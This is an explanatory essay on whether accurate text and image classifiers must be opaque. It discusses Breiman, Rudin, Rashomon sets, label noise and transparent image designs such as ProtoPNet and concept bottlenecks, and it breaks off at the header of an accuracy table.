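# The accuracy-interpretability trade-off in text and image analysis, and whether local explanations resolve it

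## What do accuracy and interpretability mean for a model that reads text or images?

The accuracy-interpretability trade-off is the idea, widespread in machine learning, that the most accurate models tend to be the hardest for people to understand. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, give the usual version. Rule sets, decision trees and linear models are easy to follow but often less accurate on complex tasks, while deep neural networks are accurate but people cannot readily see the reasons for their decisions. One proposed solution is to keep the accurate network and explain its decisions one at a time. Whether that works depends a good deal on what "interpretable" and "explain" mean, and researchers use both words loosely.

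### Classifiers and test accuracy

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. It might label an email as spam or not spam, or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. O'Connor's university lecture slides, *Text Classification* (2025), describe the aim as learning a function from a text *x* to a label *y*.

People can write such a function by hand, for example as a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "love" without "don't" before it. According to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), hand-written rules seldom work well because data change over time and the features of a text interact in more ways than a rule-writer can foresee. Most classifiers therefore learn from a training set, a collection of examples that people have labelled. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers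 that determine its behaviour, to bring its outputs closer to the labels.

A model can fit its training examples too closely and learn coincidental patterns that do not recur in new data. Researchers therefore hold back a test set and report test accuracy, the share of those examples that the model labels correctly. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a landmark of early deep learning, describes a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Counting only its first guess for each image, the network reached a test accuracy of 60.3 percent, which later networks have far exceeded.

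The accuracy gap is the difference in test accuracy between the best opaque model and the best transparent model on the same task and data. Because the gap is computed from accuracy, it can mislead when one class is rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a pie company searching a million tweets for the hundred that mention its pies. A classifier that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99 percent accurate but finds none of them. The gap is also unreliable when the test set is small. On ten documents, the difference between 70 and 50 percent accuracy is two documents and could easily be luck.

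### From words and pixels to numbers

Models compute with numbers, so text must first be converted into numbers. The oldest method is to count words. The input is a list with one number for each word in the vocabulary. For "the dog bit the man", the list has a two for "the", a one each for "dog", "bit" and "man", and zeros everywhere else. "The man bit the dog" gives the same list, because counting ignores word order. But anyone can say what each number stands for.

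Newer models mostly use learned embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, often several hundred long. Training adjusts the numbers so that words used in similar contexts, such as "spinach" and "kale", get similar lists. What a model learns from sentences about one word then carries over to the other. But no single number in the list stands for anything a person could name.

Computers already store images as numbers, so images need no such conversion. Each pixel in a colour image has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. Here too the individual entries mean little. Mumuni and Mumuni point out that a lone pixel gives a person no useful clue to a model's decision, and that pixel values can change without visibly changing the picture. Explanations of image classifiers therefore often use superpixels, which are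 patches of similar, adjoining pixels treated as one unit.

### Transparent and opaque models

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers used "interpretable" for several different properties. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person given the input and the parameters can work through every calculation by hand in a reasonable time. Decomposability is weaker and requires only that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive meaning, even if the whole model is too long to work through. In a still weaker sense, a person gets only an explanation of the output after the fact and cannot see how the model computed it. Lipton also lists an understanding of the training algorithm, which concerns how a model learns more than how it decides. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), which compares sixteen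 interpretable methods on tabular data, still uses these categories, classifying decision trees as simulatable and logistic regression as decomposable.

Logistic regression is the standard linear classifier, and a small one satisfies both. Jurafsky and Martin give an example that classifies film reviews as positive or negative using six weighted features and a constant called the bias. In their sample review, the reviewer calls the film "hokey" and the writing "second-rate" but finds the film enjoyable and the cast great.

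| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words | 3 | 2.5 | 7.50 |
| Negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.00 |
| Contains "no" | 1 | −1.2 | −1.20 |
| First- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | 1.50 |
| Contains "!" | 0 | 2.0 | 0.00 |
| Logarithm of length | 4.19 | 0.7 | 2.93 |
| Bias | | | 0.10 |
| **Sum (*z*)** | | | **0.83** |

A fixed curve, the sigmoid, then turns the sum into a probability:

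$$P(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.83}} \approx 0.70$$

Since 0.70 is above one half, the model labels the review positive. Anyone with a pocket calculator can check it.

A linear model with one weight for every word in the vocabulary would have tens of thousands of weights. The usual way to reduce that number is to add a penalty during training on the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty, called L1 regularization or the lasso, drives most weights to exactly zero. The result is a sparse linear model, which may have few enough words left to print on a page. Such a model is transparent, meaning that a person can see from its own structure how inputs lead to the output.

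Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network as logistic regression classifiers stacked on top of one another, so a single step inside one is no harder to follow than the table above. A whole deep network is hard to follow because it has so many steps and because the values passed between them have no labels such as "negative words". The ImageNet network has 500,000 units and 60 million parameters, and Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, mention networks with billions of parameters. They call the internal representations incredibly difficult to tie back to anything observable in the text or picture.

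Such a network is an opaque model, or black box, because its computation is too large or complicated for a person to follow, even with full access to it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) also applies "black box" to models that their owners keep secret. Secrecy is a separate problem, because publishing the parameters would end it but would not make a network with 60 million parameters any easier to follow.

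A model's transparency depends on more than its type. Lipton argues that a long enough rule list or a deep enough decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a readable weight can mislead, because its value depends on which other features the model has. For instance, the link between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system. A linear image classifier on raw pixels can have 150,528 weights for a single yes-or-no decision, and although the arithmetic is simple, hardly any of the weights mean anything to a reader.

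A transparent image model needs units that people can interpret more easily than pixels. One design, the concept bottleneck, adds a layer of human-readable concepts on which the prediction is intended to depend. A bird classifier might first score an image for "hooked beak" and "red wing", then choose a species from those scores alone. A person can follow that final step, but the computation from pixels to "hooked beak" usually remains a deep network. Mumuni and Mumuni also warn that building explanations into a model imposes constraints that can lower its accuracy.

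### Kinds of explanation

A global explanation covers the whole model, as the full list of weights does for the film-review classifier. A local explanation covers one decision on one input, for example by identifying two negative words that lowered a review's score. For images, the typical local explanation is a heat map, a copy of the photograph with the influential regions highlighted. The map applies only to that photograph, and Lipton cautions that moving a single pixel may produce a very different one.

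Most heat maps are feature attributions. A feature attribution gives each word, pixel or region of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. The last column of the table above is an example.

Some explanations are built into a model, such as the weights of a sparse linear model. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, which leaves the model unchanged. Often that method fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the opaque one, in many cases only near a single input. LIME, a widely used local method, does this. Built-in explanations can still be opaque. Luo and colleagues count a model as having one if it writes a sentence justifying its prediction, even though the process that produces the sentence is as opaque as the prediction itself.

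Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which earlier papers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. The paper imagines a heat map for text that highlights random meaningful words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because a silly-looking explanation would warn them of an error, but the highlighting would not show which words the model had relied on.

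A faithful explanation can also look worse than the expected one but be more useful. *CAuSE* (2025), a paper on explaining classifiers that take both pictures and text, includes an example in which the expected explanation mentions black clouds, but the explanation that the paper presents as faithful points to the picture being black and white. This is more useful because it suggests that the classifier may have been relying on a superficial shortcut.

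People therefore cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness just by reading it. As Jacovi and Goldberg put it, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers use indirect tests instead, but the results can vary with the task and the model, so the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validation as an open problem.

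Billa and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations are only approximations, while a transparent model guarantees an exact account of its own logic. This is plainly right for the six-weight classifier, because the table is the computation, but it is less safe as a general rule. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. They cite attention weights, which set how much a network draws on each word. Researchers had treated these weights as built-in explanations until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

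### Why and how

Suppose the reviewer asks why the model gave the film review its label. In ordinary use, "why" can ask which parts of the input mattered or what would have changed the outcome. The table shows which parts mattered. Two negative words subtracted 10 points from the sum, and three positive words added 7.5. Replacing one neutral word with a negative one would have changed the outcome, cutting the sum from 0.83 to −4.17 and the probability of a positive label from 70 percent to under 2 percent. Asking *how* the model reached its output means asking for the steps, which here are six multiplications, a sum and a sigmoid.

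With a model this small, one table is enough to answer all the questions, so they are easy to confuse. With an opaque model, they need separate answers. An investigator can delete words or cover patches of a photograph, see how the output changes, and learn a fair amount about what mattered without seeing any of the computation in between. Similarly, if one child recalls 7 × 8 from memory and another adds up eight sevens, both answers depend on the same two numbers and would change in the same way if the numbers did, even though the children used different methods.

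In *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020) distinguish "why", "how" and "how-to" explanations. "How-to" explanations, also known as counterfactuals, describe changes that would have produced a different output. The methods that find these changes do not take the model's internal values into account. They use "how" for explanations of the whole model, although one can also ask how a model reached a single decision. They write that post hoc methods generally explain why a model made a prediction, but not how.

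Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*. They add, conversely, that an interpretable model shows how it made a choice but not why its criteria were reasonable. For example, anyone can see that the film-review model adds half a point for every "I" or "you", but the weights don't show why pronouns should count as praise.

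### The two claims

The claim that there is a trade-off is separate from the claim that local explanations resolve it, and either could be true without the other. The first claim is that, on inputs as large as documents and photographs, more accurate models are less transparent. Mumuni and Mumuni limit it to complex problems, since simple models perform competitively on easier ones. Garouani and colleagues describe a dispute between researchers who accept an inverse relationship between accuracy and explainability and others who think it seldom appears in practice. Researchers can test this first claim by measuring the accuracy gap between transparent and opaque models on a given task.

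Local explanations are supposed to remove the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A post hoc method does not change the model, so, as Lipton notes, one can interpret an opaque model without giving up any predictive performance. It is harder to establish what a reader learns from the explanation. An unfaithful heat map is of little use, however good it looks. Even a perfectly faithful one would show a doctor only which parts of a photograph of a mole the network used to reach the label "melanoma", and not how it used them.

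## Why would accuracy cost interpretability, and must it?

The statistician Leo Breiman gave a well-known early statement of the trade-off in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). Most statisticians then worked with simple models such as linear and logistic regression. Breiman urged them to judge a model by how well it predicts new cases, and he thought simple models usually did worse on that measure.

Much of his evidence came from comparing decision trees with random forests. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions about the input that ends in a label. A random forest is a collection of perhaps 100 trees, each grown with some randomness, that vote on the label. These are some of the test errors he reported, in percent:

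| Data set | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |

Breiman graded decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and random forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. When he showed Colorado judges a large tree that predicted delays in criminal cases, he overheard one say he had always known District N was dragging its feet. Nobody could read a forest's vote among 100 trees that way. Breiman called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler explanations are better. He advised pursuing accuracy first and then trying to understand the model, which is also the approach of post hoc explanation.

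The chart many people now associate with the trade-off came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. It appears in David Gunning's slides (2016) for an August 2016 briefing to researchers who might seek funding from the agency's new explainable AI programme. The chart plots prediction accuracy against explainability, but neither axis has numbers, and the slide is labelled "Explainability (notional)". Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), also call it a "notional graph" and write that there "seems to be" an inherent tension and that the most accurate methods are "often" the least explainable. The chart illustrates its makers' belief in the trade-off and is not evidence for it.

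### What a restriction costs

A more careful argument treats interpretability as a restriction on which models one is willing to use. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, take this approach because researchers do not agree on a definition of interpretability. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be all the models under consideration and $\mathcal{H}_I$ the ones that somebody has judged interpretable. Let $R(h)$ be the probability that model $h$ mislabels a new input. Then

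$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h) \;\le\; \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}_I} R(h).$$

Whatever "interpretable" means, the best interpretable model can match but not beat the best model overall, because interpretable models are a subset of all models.

That sounds like a proof of the trade-off, but nobody gets to use the best model in a class. A training algorithm has to pick one from a finite set of examples, and it may pick badly. The error of the model it picks, $\hat{h}$, has two parts:

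$$R(\hat{h}) \;=\; \underbrace{\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h)}_{\text{approximation error}} \;+\; \underbrace{R(\hat{h}) - \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

A restriction can only raise the approximation error. It often lowers the estimation error, since a smaller class offers fewer ways to fit coincidences in the training data. Some invented percentages show how the balance can tip:

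| | Few training examples | Many training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wide class | 4 + 14 = 18 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Restricted class | 10 + 3 = 13 | 10 + 0.2 = 10.2 |

The transparent model is five points more accurate with few examples and about five points less accurate with many. If its approximation error had been 4 instead of 10, it would have been at least as accurate in both cases. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability is possible, which explains how careful researchers could report opposite findings.

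The theory also suggests when to expect each result. For a class of capacity $C$ (roughly, how many different labellings its models can produce) and $m$ training examples, the standard upper bound on estimation error shrinks like $\sqrt{C/m}$. If the class contains a model with almost no error, the bound can shrink much faster, like $C/m$. Suppose the wide class has a capacity of 10,000, the restricted class has 100, and there are a million examples. Ignoring constants, the slower rate gives a bound of 0.1 for the wide class and 0.01 for the restricted one. But if only the wide class contains a nearly perfect model, its bound also falls to 0.01, and the restricted class loses its advantage. Recognizing objects in photographs looks like this second case, since people make few errors at it.

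These are upper bounds, and large neural networks often do better than they suggest. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, cite theoretical work suggesting that networks often avoid overfitting even with more parameters than training examples. The early ImageNet network, for example, had far more parameters than training photographs. So the main statistical advantage of a small class over a deep network may be smaller than the formula implies.

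Explaining an opaque model after training does not in itself restrict the choice of model, but the same framework applies when explanations determine which models are acceptable. If a hospital will only use a network whose heat maps look sensible to doctors, or one that a simple surrogate imitates well, it is choosing from a smaller set of networks, so the inequality applies. Dziugaite and colleagues give both kinds of network as examples of restricted classes.

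### Finding the model, and testing for a gap

A transparent model may exist but be very hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with rules made of three "and" conditions joined by "or". For example, an email might be spam if it contains "free" and "offer", or "urgent" and "account", or "winner" and "claim". If a widely held conjecture about computation is true, no efficient algorithm can reliably learn an accurate rule in this short form. An efficient algorithm can learn an equally accurate rule written as a long list of three-way "or" conditions that must all hold. But with 100 yes-or-no features, there are eight million candidate conditions for the list, and the result may be unreadable. Insisting on the readable form therefore takes more computing time, and it reduces accuracy only if the search has to stop early.

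According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), the trade-off ordinarily arises when no interpretable model is among the accurate ones, and its size is the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model. Researchers can test for this on a given data set. In *Model Class Selection*, Cecil and Mentch (2025) start from the hypothesis that the simpler class contains a model as good as any in the more complex class. They train a model of each kind on part of the data and compare the models' losses (numerical penalties for error) on the examples held back. If the simpler model's average loss is higher by more than chance would explain, they reject the hypothesis and conclude there is a gap.

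They applied the test to linear models and random forests on 16 tabular data sets, with columns such as age or income. They found a gap on ten, including data on the strength of concrete, but none on the other six, including the COMPAS data on criminal reoffending. The linear model had the lower average loss on each of those six. The results followed no obvious pattern by data set size or number of columns. These mixed results are hard to reconcile with either a general trade-off or a general lack of one. The comparison also leaves out transparent models that are better than linear ones, and none of the 16 data sets consists of documents or photographs.

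### Why "not good" is hard for a simple model

For text, the approximation error arises because a linear model gives each word one weight, which can't depend on the next word. The film-review classifier described earlier, for example, subtracts 1.2 points if a review contains "no", whether the film has "no charm" or "no flaws".

Suppose a linear word-count model has to label four phrases: "good" and "not bad" as positive, "bad" and "not good" as negative. Let $b$ be the bias and $g$, $d$ and $n$ the weights on "good", "bad" and "not". The model labels a phrase positive when its sum is above zero, so it needs

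$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{good:} &\quad b + g > 0 \\
\text{not good:} &\quad b + g + n < 0 \\
\text{bad:} &\quad b + d < 0 \\
\text{not bad:} &\quad b + d + n > 0
\end{aligned}
$$

In the first two lines, adding $n$ turns a positive sum negative, so $n$ must be negative. In the last two, adding $n$ turns a negative sum positive, so $n$ must be positive. No number is both, so such a model can get at most three of the four phrases right, however much training data it has.

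Counting pairs of neighbouring words as well fixes the problem. For example, "good" can have a weight of 2, "bad" −2, "not" 0, the pair "not good" −4 and the pair "not bad" 4. The four sums, in the order above, are then 2, −2, −2 and 2, so all the labels are right. The model is still linear, and anybody can read it.

Counting pairs of words greatly increases the number of possible features. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion ordered pairs. Most of them never occur, and the lasso would set most of the remaining weights to zero, so the finished model might still be fairly short. But a model can only learn a useful weight for "not luminous" if that pair appears in its training reviews, and pairs of adjacent words don't capture the negation in "not a very good film". Counting triples would catch a few more cases, but would raise the number of possible features to 125 trillion. In the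 terms used above, each addition lowers the approximation error and tends to raise the estimation error. Breiman had described the same problem with numerical data, where 30 variables give about 40,000 features if one includes products of up to four of them.

A neural network can learn a more general rule, such as that "not" reverses the evaluative words near it, and apply it to adjectives it has rarely seen negated. A person could write that rule by hand and keep the model transparent, but Crook and colleagues doubt that this approach works in general. They point out that people understand language easily but often cannot put what they know into a form a computer can use, and that there may be too many useful features to write down. As evidence, they cite the decades researchers spent on hand-built features for images and language before networks that learned their own features outperformed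 them.

### Why a pixel is worse than a word

The word "terrible" means much the same anywhere in a review, but a pixel has no such stable meaning. The pixel in row 40, column 112 might fall on a cat's ear in one photograph and on the sofa behind the cat in the next. Aiming the camera slightly to the left would change nearly all the pixel values, but the label would still be "cat". A linear model trained on pixels attaches each weight to a position, so it can only learn whether brightness at that position tends to go with the label.

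Handwritten digits are about as favourable a case as there is for a pixel model, because each picture contains little besides one figure. Breiman used grey-scale pictures of ZIP code digits, each 16 by 16 pixels. A single tree had an error rate of 17.1 percent, a forest 6.2 percent, and a neural network designed for the data 5.1 percent. A support vector machine, which separates classes with a linear boundary, had an error rate of 4.1 percent when its features included products of up to four pixels, of which there are about 186 million.

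Combining inputs improves accuracy on both text and images, but it makes image models harder to interpret than text models. "Not good" is as easy to read as "good", so adding word pairs makes a text model longer but no more obscure. The product of four grey levels has no meaning to a human reader. To make a combination of pixels readable, someone has to turn it into a part or a concept such as "ear", and recognizing an ear is itself a hard vision problem.

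### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known critic of the trade-off. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict, and the formal analysis supports her on this point. She also makes the stronger claim that when data come as a table of meaningful features, complex classifiers often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

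Rudin sharply criticizes DARPA's chart because no data produced it. She questions whether it would be fair to compare CART, a decision tree algorithm from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. Breiman's table invites a similar complaint, because his single trees came from CART. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that CART builds a tree one split at a time by rules of thumb and never searches for the best tree overall. Modern methods can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, even on large data sets. Breiman had shown that CART trees are less accurate than forests, but he wrote as though this were true of all trees.

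Several of Rudin's examples use tabular data. One rule list for predicting rearrest has three rules, uses only age and past crimes, and is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that needs more than 130 inputs. Another example comes from the published discussion of Breiman's article. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, reported that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that the scorecard was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm.

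She also objects to comparing algorithms on a fixed data set, since in practice people improve the data as they work. Her example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included repair tickets typed by dispatchers and cable accounts from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. Interpretable models helped the team and the power engineers notice errors in the records and false assumptions, and fixing these improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did. A benchmark on fixed data doesn't measure this advantage. But the advantage depends on engineers being able to recognize when a column is wrong, which is much harder when the column contains pixel values.

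Even in the earlier paper, Rudin conceded that deep learning had brought major gains in computer vision. She added that some forms of interpretability could be built into vision models without losing accuracy, a claim that can be tested against the measured gaps for image models.

### Many good models

Rudin and her colleagues use another of Breiman's ideas to explain why simple models do so well on tabular data. He noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a regression, and many of the resulting models may have errors within 1 percent of the lowest. Breiman took this as a warning against reading too much into any one simple model, because different variables might appear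 important in another model that is just as accurate.

Rudin draws a more hopeful conclusion: if there are many good models, one of them is probably simple. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make this precise. Write $\hat{R}(h)$ for the error of a model on the training data and $\hat{h}$ for the model with the lowest such error. The Rashomon set is

$$\{\, h \in \mathcal{H} : \hat{R}(h) \le \hat{R}(\hat{h}) + \theta \,\},$$

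where $\theta$ is the extra error one is prepared to accept, for example one percentage point. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set as a share of the whole class.

Suppose the simple models were a random sample of all the models. If a fraction $r$ of all models is good, the chance that $k$ simple ones include at least one good model is about $1-(1-r)^k$. With 526 simple models, the chance is over 99 percent if $r$ is 1 percent, but about half a percent if $r$ is a thousandth of a percent. The paper calls random sampling an artificial assumption and replaces it with two more realistic conditions. The simple class must "cover" the complex one, so that every complex model has a simple model close to it. The loss must also be smooth, so that a small change in the model changes its loss only slightly. If both hold and the set of good models is large enough, it contains a simple one.

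The argument depends mainly on the covering condition, as the "not good" example shows. Many neural networks can label all four phrases correctly, so the Rashomon set may be enormous, but it contains no linear word-count model because every such model gets at least one phrase wrong. If word pairs are added as features, the simple class covers this task again. A large Rashomon set is therefore not evidence that a simple model exists unless the simple features are rich enough to express what the good models do.

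Crook and colleagues object that Rudin never shows that Rashomon sets are usually large or that large ones contain simple models. The second objection is a little unfair, because the 2019 paper gives conditions under which large sets do contain simple models. But its guarantee on test error depends on the models' true risk on new data, which nobody can compute, as the paper acknowledges. Crook and colleagues also note that a decision tree stops being readable if it has to grow very large to be accurate, and that there is no known efficient way to find the best tree in general. Rudin's fast tree algorithms weaken this last objection for tabular data, but they don't turn pixels into readable features.

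*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats the 2019 paper's rule of thumb that if several very different algorithms perform about equally well on the data, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is worthwhile. By this test, Breiman's digit errors, which range from 4.1 to 17.1 percent, are a discouraging sign for images.

### Noisy and non-noisy problems

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute the existence of many good models to noise, meaning randomness in the labels. In their medical example, whether a person will develop some condition within a year depends partly on events that no record contains.

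The argument starts with noise, which makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample of data to the next. As a result, complex models fit the training data better than they fit new data. An analyst who checks on held-back data sees this problem and switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees. A larger share of the models in that class is good, so there is a better chance of finding one that is even simpler. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that this pressure to simplify exists even if a complex process generated the data.

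Experiments support most of these steps. When the researchers randomly flipped labels in four real data sets, the tree depth that worked best on held-out data fell. Across 19 data sets, simpler classes had larger Rashomon ratios. For small decision trees on 12 data sets, the number of good trees grew on average as the researchers flipped up to a quarter of the labels. But these experiments all used tabular data, and the paper acknowledges that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments rather than tight mathematical bounds.

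By 2025 Rudin had explicitly limited her claim to problems where outcomes are noisy and simple functions can stand in for complex ones. For these problems, she writes, the Rashomon effect removes the trade-off. She treats computer vision as non-noisy, because if an image contains a chair, "it always contains a chair". She puts language in the same category and says that "unimaginably complex neural network models" now dominate both fields. So the leading critic of the trade-off does not deny it for most of the text and image problems on which people use deep networks, but she objects to applying the lesson to credit scores and parole decisions.

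Rudin's division by field is too coarse, however. By her own definition, a problem is noisy if the label is still partly random once the input is known, and this depends on the label as much as on the kind of input. A photograph nearly determines the label "contains a chair", but whether a lukewarm review counts as positive, or a sarcastic comment as toxic, may depend on which annotator read it. Medical images can pose either kind of problem. A scan nearly determines the label for a visible fracture, but not for the patient's condition a year later. If Rudin is right about noise, the accuracy gap should be smaller for sentiment, toxicity and medical outcomes than for clear-cut topics and objects.

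A smaller gap on such tasks would need careful reading, because noise shrinks the measured gap even when it changes nothing about the models. Suppose a task has two labels and a share $\rho$ of the test labels is wrong at random. A model with true accuracy $a$ then has a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-\rho) + (1-a)\rho \;=\; \rho + (1-2\rho)\,a,$$

so any gap between two models shrinks by the factor $1-2\rho$. The 2023 paper cites estimates of 8.0 to 38.5 percent label noise in real data sets. At those rates, a true gap of 10 points would measure 8.4 or only 2.3. If the noise comes from careless annotators, the opaque model is still 10 points better at the real task and the test set hides it. If the outcome itself is random, as with a future illness, the small gap is genuine, because no model can predict the random part.

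Cecil and Mentch added noise to the outcomes in four of the data sets where they had found an accuracy gap, and with enough noise their test mostly stopped detecting it. They take this as evidence that noise favours simple models. But noise also makes any real difference harder to detect, so failing to detect a gap doesn't show that the simple model is now as accurate.

The amount of data and the covering condition also limit how far noise can help transparent models of text and images. Noise helps them through estimation error, which falls as training examples accumulate, and many text classifiers start from a network that has already learned a great deal from unlabelled text. The covering condition is more plausible for some tasks than others. Word counts and word pairs can express much of what makes a review positive, so the prediction of a small gap is reasonable for sentiment. In medical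 scans, however noisy the labels are, a linear model on raw pixels cannot represent a tumour that appears in a different place in each patient.

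## How much accuracy do transparent image models lose?

A linear model on raw pixels fails when an object moves within the frame, so every competitive image classifier contains a deep network. Transparent image models are designed to make part of that network's computation easy to check, while the rest stays opaque. The four main designs differ in which part a person can check.

### Four designs

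BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge introduced in 2019, cuts a photograph into small overlapping patches, for example 33 by 33 pixels each. A deep network looks at each patch $x_p$ on its own and gives it an evidence score $e_c$ for every class $c$. The score for a class is the average over all $N$ patches:

$$S_c(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} e_c(x_p)$$

The model classifies a photograph much as a word-count model classifies a sentence, by adding up the evidence from each patch and ignoring how the patches are arranged. A map of the patch scores therefore accounts exactly for the class score. It does not show why a patch of fur counts as evidence for "cat", because the deep network computes the patch scores. The model also cannot use facts about how parts fit together, such as the length of a bird's legs compared with its body.

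ProtoPNet, which Chen, Rudin and colleagues also introduced in 2019, compares patches with stored examples. Training produces a set of prototypes, lists of numbers that each correspond to a patch of a real training photograph. For a new image, a deep network turns each patch into a list of numbers $z_p$, measures its similarity to every prototype $q_j$, and keeps the best match for each prototype. The class score is a weighted sum of those matches:

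$$S_c(x) = \sum_j w_{cj}\,\max_p\, \mathrm{sim}(z_p, q_j)$$

A reader learns, for example, that the model chose "cardinal" because the crest in this photograph resembles the crest in a training photograph of a cardinal.

ProtoPNet is awkward to train, because the network has to learn useful features and match prototypes to them while both keep changing. Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, avoid this by fixing the prototypes in advance. Their model, also called OPAL, reserves five output channels for each class. At every location in the image, all the channels compete for shares $A_k$ that add up to 1, so one location cannot strongly support two channels. Each channel then keeps only its highest share. Carretero and colleagues describe the last step as finding the nearest of several fixed class vectors, which amounts to choosing the class whose five channels have the largest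 total:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \sum_{k \in \text{channels of } c} \max_p A_k(p)$$

Each prediction comes with five marked locations, one for each channel in the sum.

The concept bottleneck, described earlier with the example of a bird classifier, comes from Koh and colleagues in 2020. It has two steps:

$$x \;\xrightarrow{\;g\;}\; (c_1, \dots, c_k) \;\xrightarrow{\;f\;}\; y$$

Here $g$ is the deep network that scores the concepts, and $f$ is the step from those scores to the label. If $f$ is linear, each concept contributes its weight times its score, as in the film-review table. A person can also correct a score. If a melanoma model gives a mole a high score for "streaks" but a doctor sees none, the doctor can set that score to zero and check whether the prediction changes. People have labelled concepts for very few image collections, so many newer versions use a language model to list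 suitable concepts. A vision-language model, trained to match pictures with captions, then scores each image for each concept.

*CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar bottleneck, but its features have no names. The network learns 50 general features $f$ and assigns five to each class, so the class scores are $y = Wf$, where every entry of $W$ is 0 or 1. Many similar classes share four of their five features, which makes it easy to see what separates them. In a smaller version with three features per class, the Shiny Cowbird and the Bronzed Cowbird differ only in a feature that responds to a red eye. A person has to work out that this feature means "red eye" by looking at where it activates.

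B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2022, have no short final step. Instead, every layer has a form that lets one trace the class score back to the pixels exactly. An ordinary unit computes a weighted sum $w \cdot x$ of its inputs $x$. A B-cos unit uses weights of length one and shrinks that sum when the inputs do not line up with the weights:

$$\text{output} = |\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}\; (w \cdot x)$$

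With $B = 2$, a sum of 3 and a cosine of 0.6 give an output of 1.8. For any one image, each shrinking factor is just a number, so each layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, and the whole stack reduces to a single matrix:

$$S(x) = W_L(x) \cdots W_2(x)\, W_1(x)\, x = W(x)\,x$$

The contribution of pixel $i$ to class $c$ is $W_{ci}(x)\,x_i$, and these contributions add up exactly to the class score. Many post hoc heat maps only estimate such contributions. But $W(x)$ is different for every image, and understanding how the network computed it requires tracing back through all the layers.

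### The measured gaps

The fairest way to measure an accuracy gap is to build the transparent and opaque classifiers on the same network and test them on the same data. Carretero and colleagues compared prototype designs in this way, and Norrenbrock and colleagues did the same for CHiQPM. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared concept bottlenecks with an opaque classifier that used the same image encoder, the deep network that turns an image into a list of numbers. Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, made a similar comparison on photographs of people performing 200 kinds of action. These are some of the test accuracies, in percent:

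| Design | Task | Opaque | Transparent | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
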